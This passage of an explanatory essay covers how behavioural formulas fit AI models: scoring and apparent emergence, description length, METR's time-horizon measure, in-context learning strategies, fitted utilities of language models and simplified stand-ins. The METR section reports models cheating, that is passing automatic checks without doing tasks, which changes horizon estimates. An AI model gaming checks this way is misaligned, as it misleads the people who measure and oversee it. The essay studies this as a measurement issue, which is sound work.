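| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Suppose a model's per-symbol accuracy improves steadily, but the score counts only answers with every symbol correct. The model seems to make almost no progress as its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, then seems to acquire the ability quickly between 80% and 99%.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the choice of score can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic tasks and models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. They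 also deliberately produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing suitable scores.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training text, instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then performance rose. This also happened with continuous scores. So although all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps in performance, it probably doesn't explain all of them.

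Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but may not show how much better. If he is right, whether progress looks sudden depends on the scale, because stretching part of the vertical axis can turn a gentle slope into a jump. Researchers can still choose a score that suits their purpose. Someone who wants to use a model as a calculator needs all ten digits to be right, so for them the jump is real. To forecast that jump, though, researchers should track the accuracy per symbol. We can't tell from either curve whether the networks switched to a new procedure along the way.

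### The price of an extra variable

Adding a variable to a regression can only improve its best fit to the training data, even if the variable is pure noise. A fair comparison must therefore charge for complexity. *Description length* does this by adding the bits needed to state a model $M$ to the bits needed to state the data $D$ once the model is known:

$$L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D\mid M), \qquad L(D\mid M) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i$$

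The second part is the log loss multiplied by the number of cases. For a regression with $k$ fitted coefficients, the first part is roughly

$$L(M) \approx \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$$

The factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ arises because a coefficient's margin of error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Stating a coefficient more precisely than the data can determine it is pointless, so the number of values worth distinguishing grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Picking out one of them takes about $\log_2\sqrt{n} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits.

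The maze researchers fitted each regression on 80% of 5,239 mazes, or about 4,190. Each extra coefficient adds $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 4190$, or about 6 bits, to the description length. Encoding the outcomes using only the overall success rate of 71.4% takes about 0.86 bits per maze, or 3,620 bits in all. A new variable has to reduce this total by more than 6 bits, or less than 0.2%, to justify its inclusion. Maze width in the example above would reduce it by about 0.09 bits per maze, or more than 380 bits in all, so it would easily meet this threshold despite adding nothing to accuracy. A conventional significance test at the 5% level requires a reduction of only about 2.8 bits.

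Searching for variables also adds to the description length. There are 165 ways to pick three variables from eleven, so stating which three takes another 7.4 bits. The penalty should be larger for a researcher who tries hundreds of candidates and reports the best than for one who proposed the same formula at the outset.

Many researchers use held-out data to check whether a formula is too complex, since one that has fitted noise will do worse on new cases. The reanalysis of METR's data shows that whether extra flexibility helps depends on where it is added. METR had tried replacing the straight line in its formula with a separate flexible curve for each AI model, but this did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions by fitting one flexible curve for all 26 models together.

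How simple a description is depends on the language it is written in. Doubling a number in binary only requires adding a zero at the end, so 111 (seven) becomes 1110 (fourteen). Doubling a decimal number takes a rule for each digit and a rule for carrying. Multiplying by ten, however, is easier in decimal than in binary. Likewise, describing the number of steps to the cheese takes one word in a language with a built-in instruction for finding routes, but a whole search procedure in a language without one.

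This dependence has a mathematical limit. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same object differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But such a translator could take thousands of bits, far more than a difference of 6 bits. A network's own operations are another language. A formula that is short on paper may be hard for the network to compute, so its shortness is weak evidence that the network uses it.

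### The range of inputs

A random split tests a formula on more cases of the same kind as those used to fit it. That is enough if the formula will only be used on such cases. Otherwise, there is a risk of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used to fit the formula and the inputs it is later used on.

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. If a random split puts one task in the training data and a close relative in the test data, the test is weak evidence of how well the formula predicts unfamiliar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian therefore held out whole families. They also varied the weights. If every task has equal weight, a family of 20 counts 20 times as much as a family of one, whereas if every family has equal weight, both count the same. METR's compromise gives the larger family about 4.5 times the weight, the square root of 20. All three weightings are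 reasonable, but each tests the formula on a different mixture of tasks.

Inputs that look varied may still have a lot in common. In ForageWorld, a single formula could decode an agent's position in many different arenas. But all the arenas had the same size and orientation, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest is probably why one formula worked in all of them.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure behind METR's data, the *50% time horizon*, to express the abilities of AI models in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

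METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times of this kind and relies on an expert's value. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time. At the 50% horizon, $t_{50}$, the left side is zero. The formula can therefore also take the form

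$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\log_2\frac{t_{50}}{t}$$

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers, rounds the longer time to 4 hours 50 minutes.) These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80%, the left side is $\ln 4$, or 1.386. The ratio of 289 minutes to 27 minutes is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so

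$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.405$$

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.405}$, or about two thirds. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.405\times 0.73 \approx -0.297, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.297}} \approx 0.43$$

The curve therefore predicts success on about 43% of attempts at eight-hour tasks, not much below the 50% at the horizon. It puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and be sensitive to any broken ones. Even the 43% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, since METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR increased this number to 31 and the whole suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026).

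The shape of the fitted curve can cause an AI model's horizon to fall when the model succeeds at more short tasks. A commenter in the forum thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* suggested that Claude would have had a lower 50% horizon if it had succeeded at 15-second tasks. More successes on short tasks make the curve steeper, and if most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon, a steeper curve can cross 50% at a shorter task length. The variant that Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline reduces this problem by fitting one slope for all AI models, and it also predicts held-out results better.

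Their flexible curve shows that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve had better average scores than their baseline under every combination of score and weighting, mainly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models it hardly differs from METR's curve, so the calculation for Claude would change little.

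Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be better measures of ability on these tasks than of the human time at which a model's success rate is 50%. Human time can predict an AI model's success even if the model doesn't work out how long a human would take.

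For the newest models, the definition of success matters more than the curve. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it passes a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, this scoring decision changes the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work, but less clearly for measuring what it could do, because a cheating run does not show whether the model could have succeeded honestly.

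METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Researchers need tasks that the model usually fails to locate that point, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The upper end of the interval is also far beyond the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

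Even a precise horizon would describe only certain kinds of work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an automatic check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work, such as the absence of other people or AI agents, and concludes that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reported similarly exponential trends there, although the horizons differed. The measure therefore seems better for tracking the pace of progress than for judging which jobs a model can do.

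Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His comparison uses different tasks and ways of judging success, so it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it does count against using the chart to forecast progress on other work.

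METR widened its range of tasks in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the tests useful.

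### What to report with a measure

A reader can judge a summary measure only if its authors also report:

- exactly what counted as a success, including how they treated cheating and unclear cases;
- how well a constant guess and the best existing simple formula do, and how much repeated runs of the same case vary;
- log loss or the Brier score as well as accuracy, with margins of error;
- how many variables and formulas they tried, including those they dropped;
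- where the inputs came from, which ones they excluded, how they weighted the rest and how they split them for testing;
- how the result changes under at least one other reasonable set of choices;
- whether they claim only that the measure predicts the behaviour, or also that the network uses it.

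## Behavioural models of language models and what their fit leaves open

The maze regressions and METR's time horizon predict only whether an attempt succeeds. Researchers have also fitted formulas to the detailed outputs of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and some of these formulas are right well over 90% of the time. Even a fit that close doesn't show that the network carries out the calculation in the formula, because quite different calculations may fit equally well, and the formula may fit only the kinds of input that researchers tested.

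### Memorising and generalising

Language models can often work out a task from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied it by training small transformers on artificial tasks.

In the simplest task, an urn holds several types of ball in fixed proportions. The network is given a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from one urn and predicts the next ball. Each training run uses sequences from a fixed collection of urns, and the size of the collection ranged from 4 to 4,096 urns across runs.

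The researchers compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The *memorising predictor* has a table of the training urns. It calculates how probable each urn is, given the draws so far, and averages the urns' proportions using these probabilities as weights. The *generalising predictor* has no table and starts from the assumption that all proportions are equally likely, which leads to a simple rule:

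$$P(\text{next ball is type } k) = \frac{n_k+1}{n+m}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of balls of type $k$ so far, $n$ is the number of balls of all types and $m$ is the number of types. (The paper leaves $m$ out of the denominator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.)

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and the first ten draws are all red. The memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on the first urn, so it gives red a probability of 80%. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 11/12, or 92%. The memorising predictor's answer is better if the balls come from a training urn, but the generalising predictor's is probably better if they come from a new one.

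Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number behaved like the generalising predictor at first and moved towards the memorising one later in training. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks, estimating a linear relationship from noisy examples and labelling items.

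To predict when the change happens, Wurgaft and her or his co-authors treated the output as a weighted average of the memorising prediction $M$ and the generalising prediction $G$:

$$\text{output} = wM + (1-w)G, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M) - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

$N$ is the number of training steps. $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the two predictors' average losses on the training urns, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ are the sizes of their compressed code, a practical estimate of description length. The only fitted parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

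The memorising program has to include the table of urns, so it is usually longer. Early in training, $N$ is small, the second term dominates, and most of the weight goes to the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training urns, so the first term grows as training continues and the weight shifts. The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$, which happens after

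$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma(L_G-L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the training needed. Adding urns makes the table longer, so the formula implies that the switch to memorising comes disproportionately later.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to networks from 11 training runs at many points during training, and repeated this in 72 settings with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. The formula's predictions had a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in the linear task, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task, and a mean agreement of 0.92 in the labelling task. The researchers tested the fit on a held-out 20% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks. This test is fairly easy, since a held-out network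 may differ from one used for fitting only by a little more training.

The formula has only three parameters, whereas an earlier method fitted a separate weight for every combination, which would take more than 900 parameters in many of these settings. Flexible curve fitting therefore does not explain the good fit. However, the researchers also made some choices that are not counted among the three parameters. They applied the formula only after an initial period of training, and they used their judgement to decide when that period ended. In three of the 72 settings, the formula gave memorising too little weight, so they multiplied the program size of the generalising predictor by five.

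Some predictions also failed. In ordinary training, $w$ often levelled off before reaching 1. Gradually making the training adjustments smaller helped, but not reliably. In the longest runs, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implies.

The researchers believe the mixture's predictive power supports it as a faithful abstraction, but they state that they don't explain how a network weights the two solutions. A network's output can look like a mixture even if no part of the network computes $M$ or $G$. For example, after ten red balls, an equal mixture of the predictions above gives red 86%, and so does a single rule that adds two to each count instead of one (12/14). Longer sequences would distinguish the two, because after a hundred red balls the mixture gives 90% and the single rule gives 98%. But outputs alone can't rule out a calculation that always gives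 the same answers as the mixture without computing $M$ and $G$ separately.

The paper gives good reason to expect more than one mechanism, even though the same formula fits both tasks. In earlier studies of the labelling task, generalising depended on *induction heads*, attention heads that complete patterns such as "ABABA". The urn networks have only one layer and never form induction heads. The formula seems best read as an account, at Marr's top level, of why a network ends up memorising or generalising given its training data and a bias towards simple solutions.

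To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to find separate components that produce $M$ and $G$. Disabling the components that produce $M$ should leave a network that predicts like $G$, and changing whatever represents the formula's weight should move the output between $M$ and $G$ by the amount the formula gives. It would be easier to test the formula on sequences from new urns. So far, the researchers have fitted it only to sequences from training tasks, where the difference between memorising and generalising matters less.

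### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a much bolder claim about what is inside language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative, mainly pairs with similar estimated values. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

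They fitted these answers with a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. For a choice between $x$ and $y$, the gap between the two means, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and each has a variance of 1, the predicted probability of choosing the one with the higher mean is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%.

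This requires fitting about 1,000 numbers for each language model, two per outcome, but it still cannot fit every possible set of answers. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, with $x$ beating $y$, $y$ beating $z$ and $z$ beating $x$. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

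The result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four topics (religion, animals, countries and policy). Accuracy on held-out choices ranged from 88.9% to 100%, with a mean of 94.4%.

These figures show that the answers follow a stable ranking, but not what produces the ranking. A program that always chose the description with the more cheerful words would also produce no cycles, and a utility function would predict its choices very well. Mazeika and his co-authors nevertheless conclude that language models have values "in a meaningful sense". The evidence from choices alone supports little more than what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as an agent with preferences because this predicts its behaviour.

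The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utility of each outcome from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted utilities did. The researchers took this as evidence that value systems are internal representations and "not just external phenomena".

However, a probe might be picking up how pleasant a description sounds, which would also predict the choices. It also reads activations from one outcome at a time, whereas the model chooses between two presented together. To show that a model uses the utility, researchers could change the activations for one outcome in the direction the probe has found, without changing the text. With variances of 1, the formula predicts that raising the utility of one of two equally ranked outcomes by one unit should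 increase its share of choices from 50% to 76%.

The study's one kind of intervention was to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to copy the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers describe this as reshaping the model's underlying preferences. But the training directly adjusted the probabilities of answering "A" and "B", so higher agreement on the same type of question is weak evidence that an internal utility changed.

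Open-ended questions provide somewhat better evidence. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to another format, though the questions are still hypothetical.

### Order, framing and incentives

Soon after the paper appeared, readers objected that some answers depended more on the order of the options than on their content. The researchers replied in an appendix that models use position to express indifference. For example, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and it improved held-out accuracy for many models.

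However, the same results would appear if models had a bias towards one position that outweighed weak preferences. Suppose a preference for $x$ adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, while a bias towards the first option, "A", adds 5 to the log-odds of choosing that. The model answers "A" 99.8% of the time when $x$ comes first and 98.2% of the time when $x$ comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses $x$ about 51% of the time, which looks like indifference, although the preference alone would give 73%. Averaging cancels much of the bias under both explanations, so we cannot tell from the better fit which is correct. The exact probabilities could distinguish them, because a truly indifferent model would have the same probability of answering "A" in both orders.

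Framing is a more serious problem. In the forum thread *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a commenter accepted that models have reasonably consistent ethical preferences but argued that their size, and probably their direction, changes with the framing. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world, so a model's choice may reflect which observation is better news rather than which outcome it would bring about. For example, one of the 500 outcomes is that the US central bank raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. A low utility for this outcome might reflect a preference against higher rates or an inference that inflation must be high.

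In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues help with the second problem by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then find the costs that would best explain the decision given those probabilities.

Mazeika and his co-authors found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, across different option labels, and when the question followed long passages of software code. But the alternative framings they tested were close paraphrases, such as "Which of these choices would you select?", and do not address the commenter's objection.

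A high overall correlation also leaves room for large changes in the paper's most widely discussed result, its *exchange rates*. The researchers fitted the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives in one country, with the curve $U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X$. If two goods have the same slope $a$, then $N$ units of $X$ are worth as much as $M$ units of $Y$ when

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

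The researchers reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. How surprising this is depends on the slope $a$ of the fitted curves. A gap of 0.23 between $b_Y$ and $b_X$ gives an exchange rate of 1.26 if $a = 1$, but 10 if $a = 0.1$. If a model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, a small difference between two countries therefore produces a large exchange rate. The researchers excluded curves with a mean squared error above 0.05, but this cutoff still allows typical errors of about 0.22 and does not exclude flat curves. The exchange rates need much stronger evidence than the general ranking.

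A further test is whether a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly. *Do LLMs have desires* explains that this is hard to set up because it needs tasks on which a model does better when it has a reason to try harder. Demanding a model's "absolute best effort" did not improve its results on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. The experimenters therefore used those tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also tested its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its full title reports "A Utility-Behavior Gap". If that gap is real, the rankings predict how models answer comparison questions but are a poor guide to what affects their work.

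Coherence may not extend to every comparison task either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests models that assign dollar values to items on behalf of a person whose tastes they have read about. The paper points out that passing a test of coherence would not show that the values are the right ones, and this also applies to the different task of models stating their own preferences.

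### Simplified stand-ins

The studies above fitted formulas to outputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) instead replaced part of a transformer with a simpler version and checked whether the network still behaved the same way. Researchers often simplify activations to interpret them, for instance by plotting only the directions in which they vary most, but this is safe only if the discarded detail does not affect the network's behaviour.

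The main experiment used sequences of brackets such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 sequences. Its first layer appeared to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and its second layer used the depth to find the right opening bracket.

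The second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers. Each position $i$ has a *query* $q_i$, each earlier position $j$ has a *key* $k_j$, and the share of attention that $i$ pays to $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

In one stand-in, the researchers replaced $q_i$ and $k_j$ with their projections onto the few directions that captured most of the variation in a sample of 1,000 training sequences. In another, they grouped similar keys and similar queries and replaced each with the average of its group. In a third, they kept the original keys and queries but gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

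With only four directions, the first stand-in made almost exactly the same predictions as the full network on new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the full network was still almost always right, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. Part of this difference could come from length, because the sequences with familiar arrangements were also much shorter than typical training sequences. The researchers divided the new arrangements into shorter and longer sequences to help separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar arrangements.

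When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the full network was about 75% accurate. A stand-in with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases the full network got right. The simplified activations seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information may be enough when few brackets compete for attention, but not in longer or deeper sequences.

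The third stand-in matched the network on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper nesting, whereas the other stand-ins would have led them to underestimate it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The stand-ins' predictions matched those of the full networks less often in the new languages, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest failures came from simplifying a head that behaved like an induction head. When the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, agreement fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages.

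These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to current language models. Including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might also close some of the gaps. But the experiments show that a simplification can pass a demanding test on familiar inputs and still leave out something the network relies on for other inputs. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. For a long time they studied the retina with simple bars and grids, which could not reveal that some of its cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

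### What separates the three fits

How closely a model fits is a poor guide to how much each study shows about processing. The four-direction stand-in matched its network almost perfectly on familiar arrangements, more closely than most of the fitted utilities matched their data, but it failed as soon as the arrangements changed.

It is more useful to compare the studies by what they varied. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the training data, the amount of training and the size of the network, so their formula is well supported as an account of when networks memorise, but they changed nothing inside a trained network. Friedman and colleagues did make such changes, which gave them direct evidence about what one attention head needs on a given set of inputs, though not on other inputs. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording of their questions and read the activations without changing them.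 Their results are therefore good evidence that the models rank outcomes stably under one type of question, but weak evidence that a value system drives what the models do.

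## Whether a good predictor explains

People who agree on how well a formula predicts a network's behaviour can still disagree about whether it explains anything. Some think good predictions are all we should ask of a theory, while others think a model explains a behaviour only if it describes the parts that produce it. Some philosophers of AI hold the second view but object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals.

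### Prediction as the test of a theory

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended theories with obviously false assumptions. Economists often predict what firms will do by assuming that managers solve equations to maximise profit, although managers don't. Friedman argued that these predictions only require firms to behave *as if* their managers did. In the same way, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by calculating the best angles, even if the player knows no geometry. This works because someone whose shots were far from the best wouldn't be an expert.

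Friedman's simplest example was the law of falling bodies, $s = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $s$ is the distance fallen, $t$ is the time and $g$ is about 32 feet per second per second. The law is exact only in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but badly for a feather or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. According to the formula, the ball from the aeroplane should fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and then be moving at 800 feet per second, but a real ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. The air at 30,000 feet is thinner than at roof level, so the formula does worse in the case that is closer to a vacuum. Friedman concluded that people have to find out where a theory works by testing its predictions, not by checking its assumptions, and that the circumstances in which it works are part of the theory.

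Friedman also imagined predicting where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get. The rule may predict well even though leaves don't seek anything. But Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that sunlight helps leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. So even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to look for mechanisms. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that Friedman's essay is an ambiguous mixture from which readers can construct several positions, and reinterprets it as a statement of realism.

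The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought good predictors could be more than useful. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asked in what sense beliefs exist. People predict one another's actions by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett thought this could work because of a pattern in the behaviour itself, while some other philosophers thought it could work only if the brain contains structures that correspond to beliefs.

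Dennett made this precise with pictures that each consist of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced all of them by printing black and white stripes and adding different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the dots that don't fit may take fewer. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

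Identifying one wrong dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots take about 90 bits, plus perhaps a few dozen to describe the stripes. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them would take over 2,000 bits, but a code designed for that error rate needs only about 730, so the stripes still shorten the description. If noise flips each dot with a probability of one half, knowing about the stripes saves no bits.

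The maze formula passes this test. If the mazes are already known, encoding the 4,190 outcomes from the overall success rate alone takes about 3,620 bits. With the three-distance formula, it is enough to record where its predictions are wrong. At 82.4% accuracy, this takes about 0.67 bits per maze, or 2,810 in all. Specifying the choice of variables and the coefficients adds about 30 bits, which leaves the description nearly 800 bits shorter. The formula therefore captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even if no part of the network measures a distance.

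But the pattern is in the mouse's choices. "Output is twice the input" also captures a real pattern in what the adding program and the look-up program print, but it doesn't distinguish the two programs. A researcher could also apply Dennett's criterion to records of memory cells or activations, which would contain different patterns for the two programs.

### Models that describe the parts

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard for neuroscience in 2011. On their account, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism behind it and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the contrast between mechanistic models and descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal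 structure.

By this standard, the maze formula describes the mouse's choices but does not explain them. It could explain them only if some part of the network represented the number of steps to the cheese, and changing that part changed the choice roughly as the coefficient implies. An account of the adding program meets the standard because its variables correspond to memory cells and it correctly predicts the effect of overwriting one.

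In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply a similar idea to neural networks. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic (they trace how one step produces the next) and falsifiable (tests could show them wrong).

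They also distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which concerns only the outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which also requires an explanation to get the intermediate steps right. Suppose an explanation $E$ implies activations $s_i$ at each layer $i$, and the network's actual activations are $x_i$. Then $E$ is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that each $s_i$ matches $x_i$. The explanation that the look-up program adds has perfect behavioural faithfulness from 0 to 99, but it implies a second copy of the input that the program never makes.

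Matching the steps is not enough, because an explanation could match every number in the look-up program's unread log and still be wrong about the printed answer. This is presumably why the definition needs the causal requirement as well as the matching one. The definition also covers only the inputs in $D$, so an explanation that is faithful on those inputs may be unfaithful on others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, as Dennett connected patterns with it, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. An explanation of a network could meet Kaplan and Craver's criteria and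 still be too long for any person to follow.

Another assumption is that a network has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structures. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Their example is *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. When researchers allow a longer list, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and they have no agreed principle for deciding which list is right.

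Many researchers treat this splitting as a defect. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They compare the splitting with biology, where a neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism and also have its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real than the other.

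This seems right about the level of detail, but it doesn't make every explanation a matter of convenience. "The program adds" and "the program uses an adder built from these transistors" can both be true. But if the program got a printed number by adding the input to itself, then it didn't read that number from a table.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams and colleagues call the split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading". They do not deny that different algorithms can produce the same outputs, but they complain that researchers who stress this point tend to neglect what careful behavioural work can contribute.

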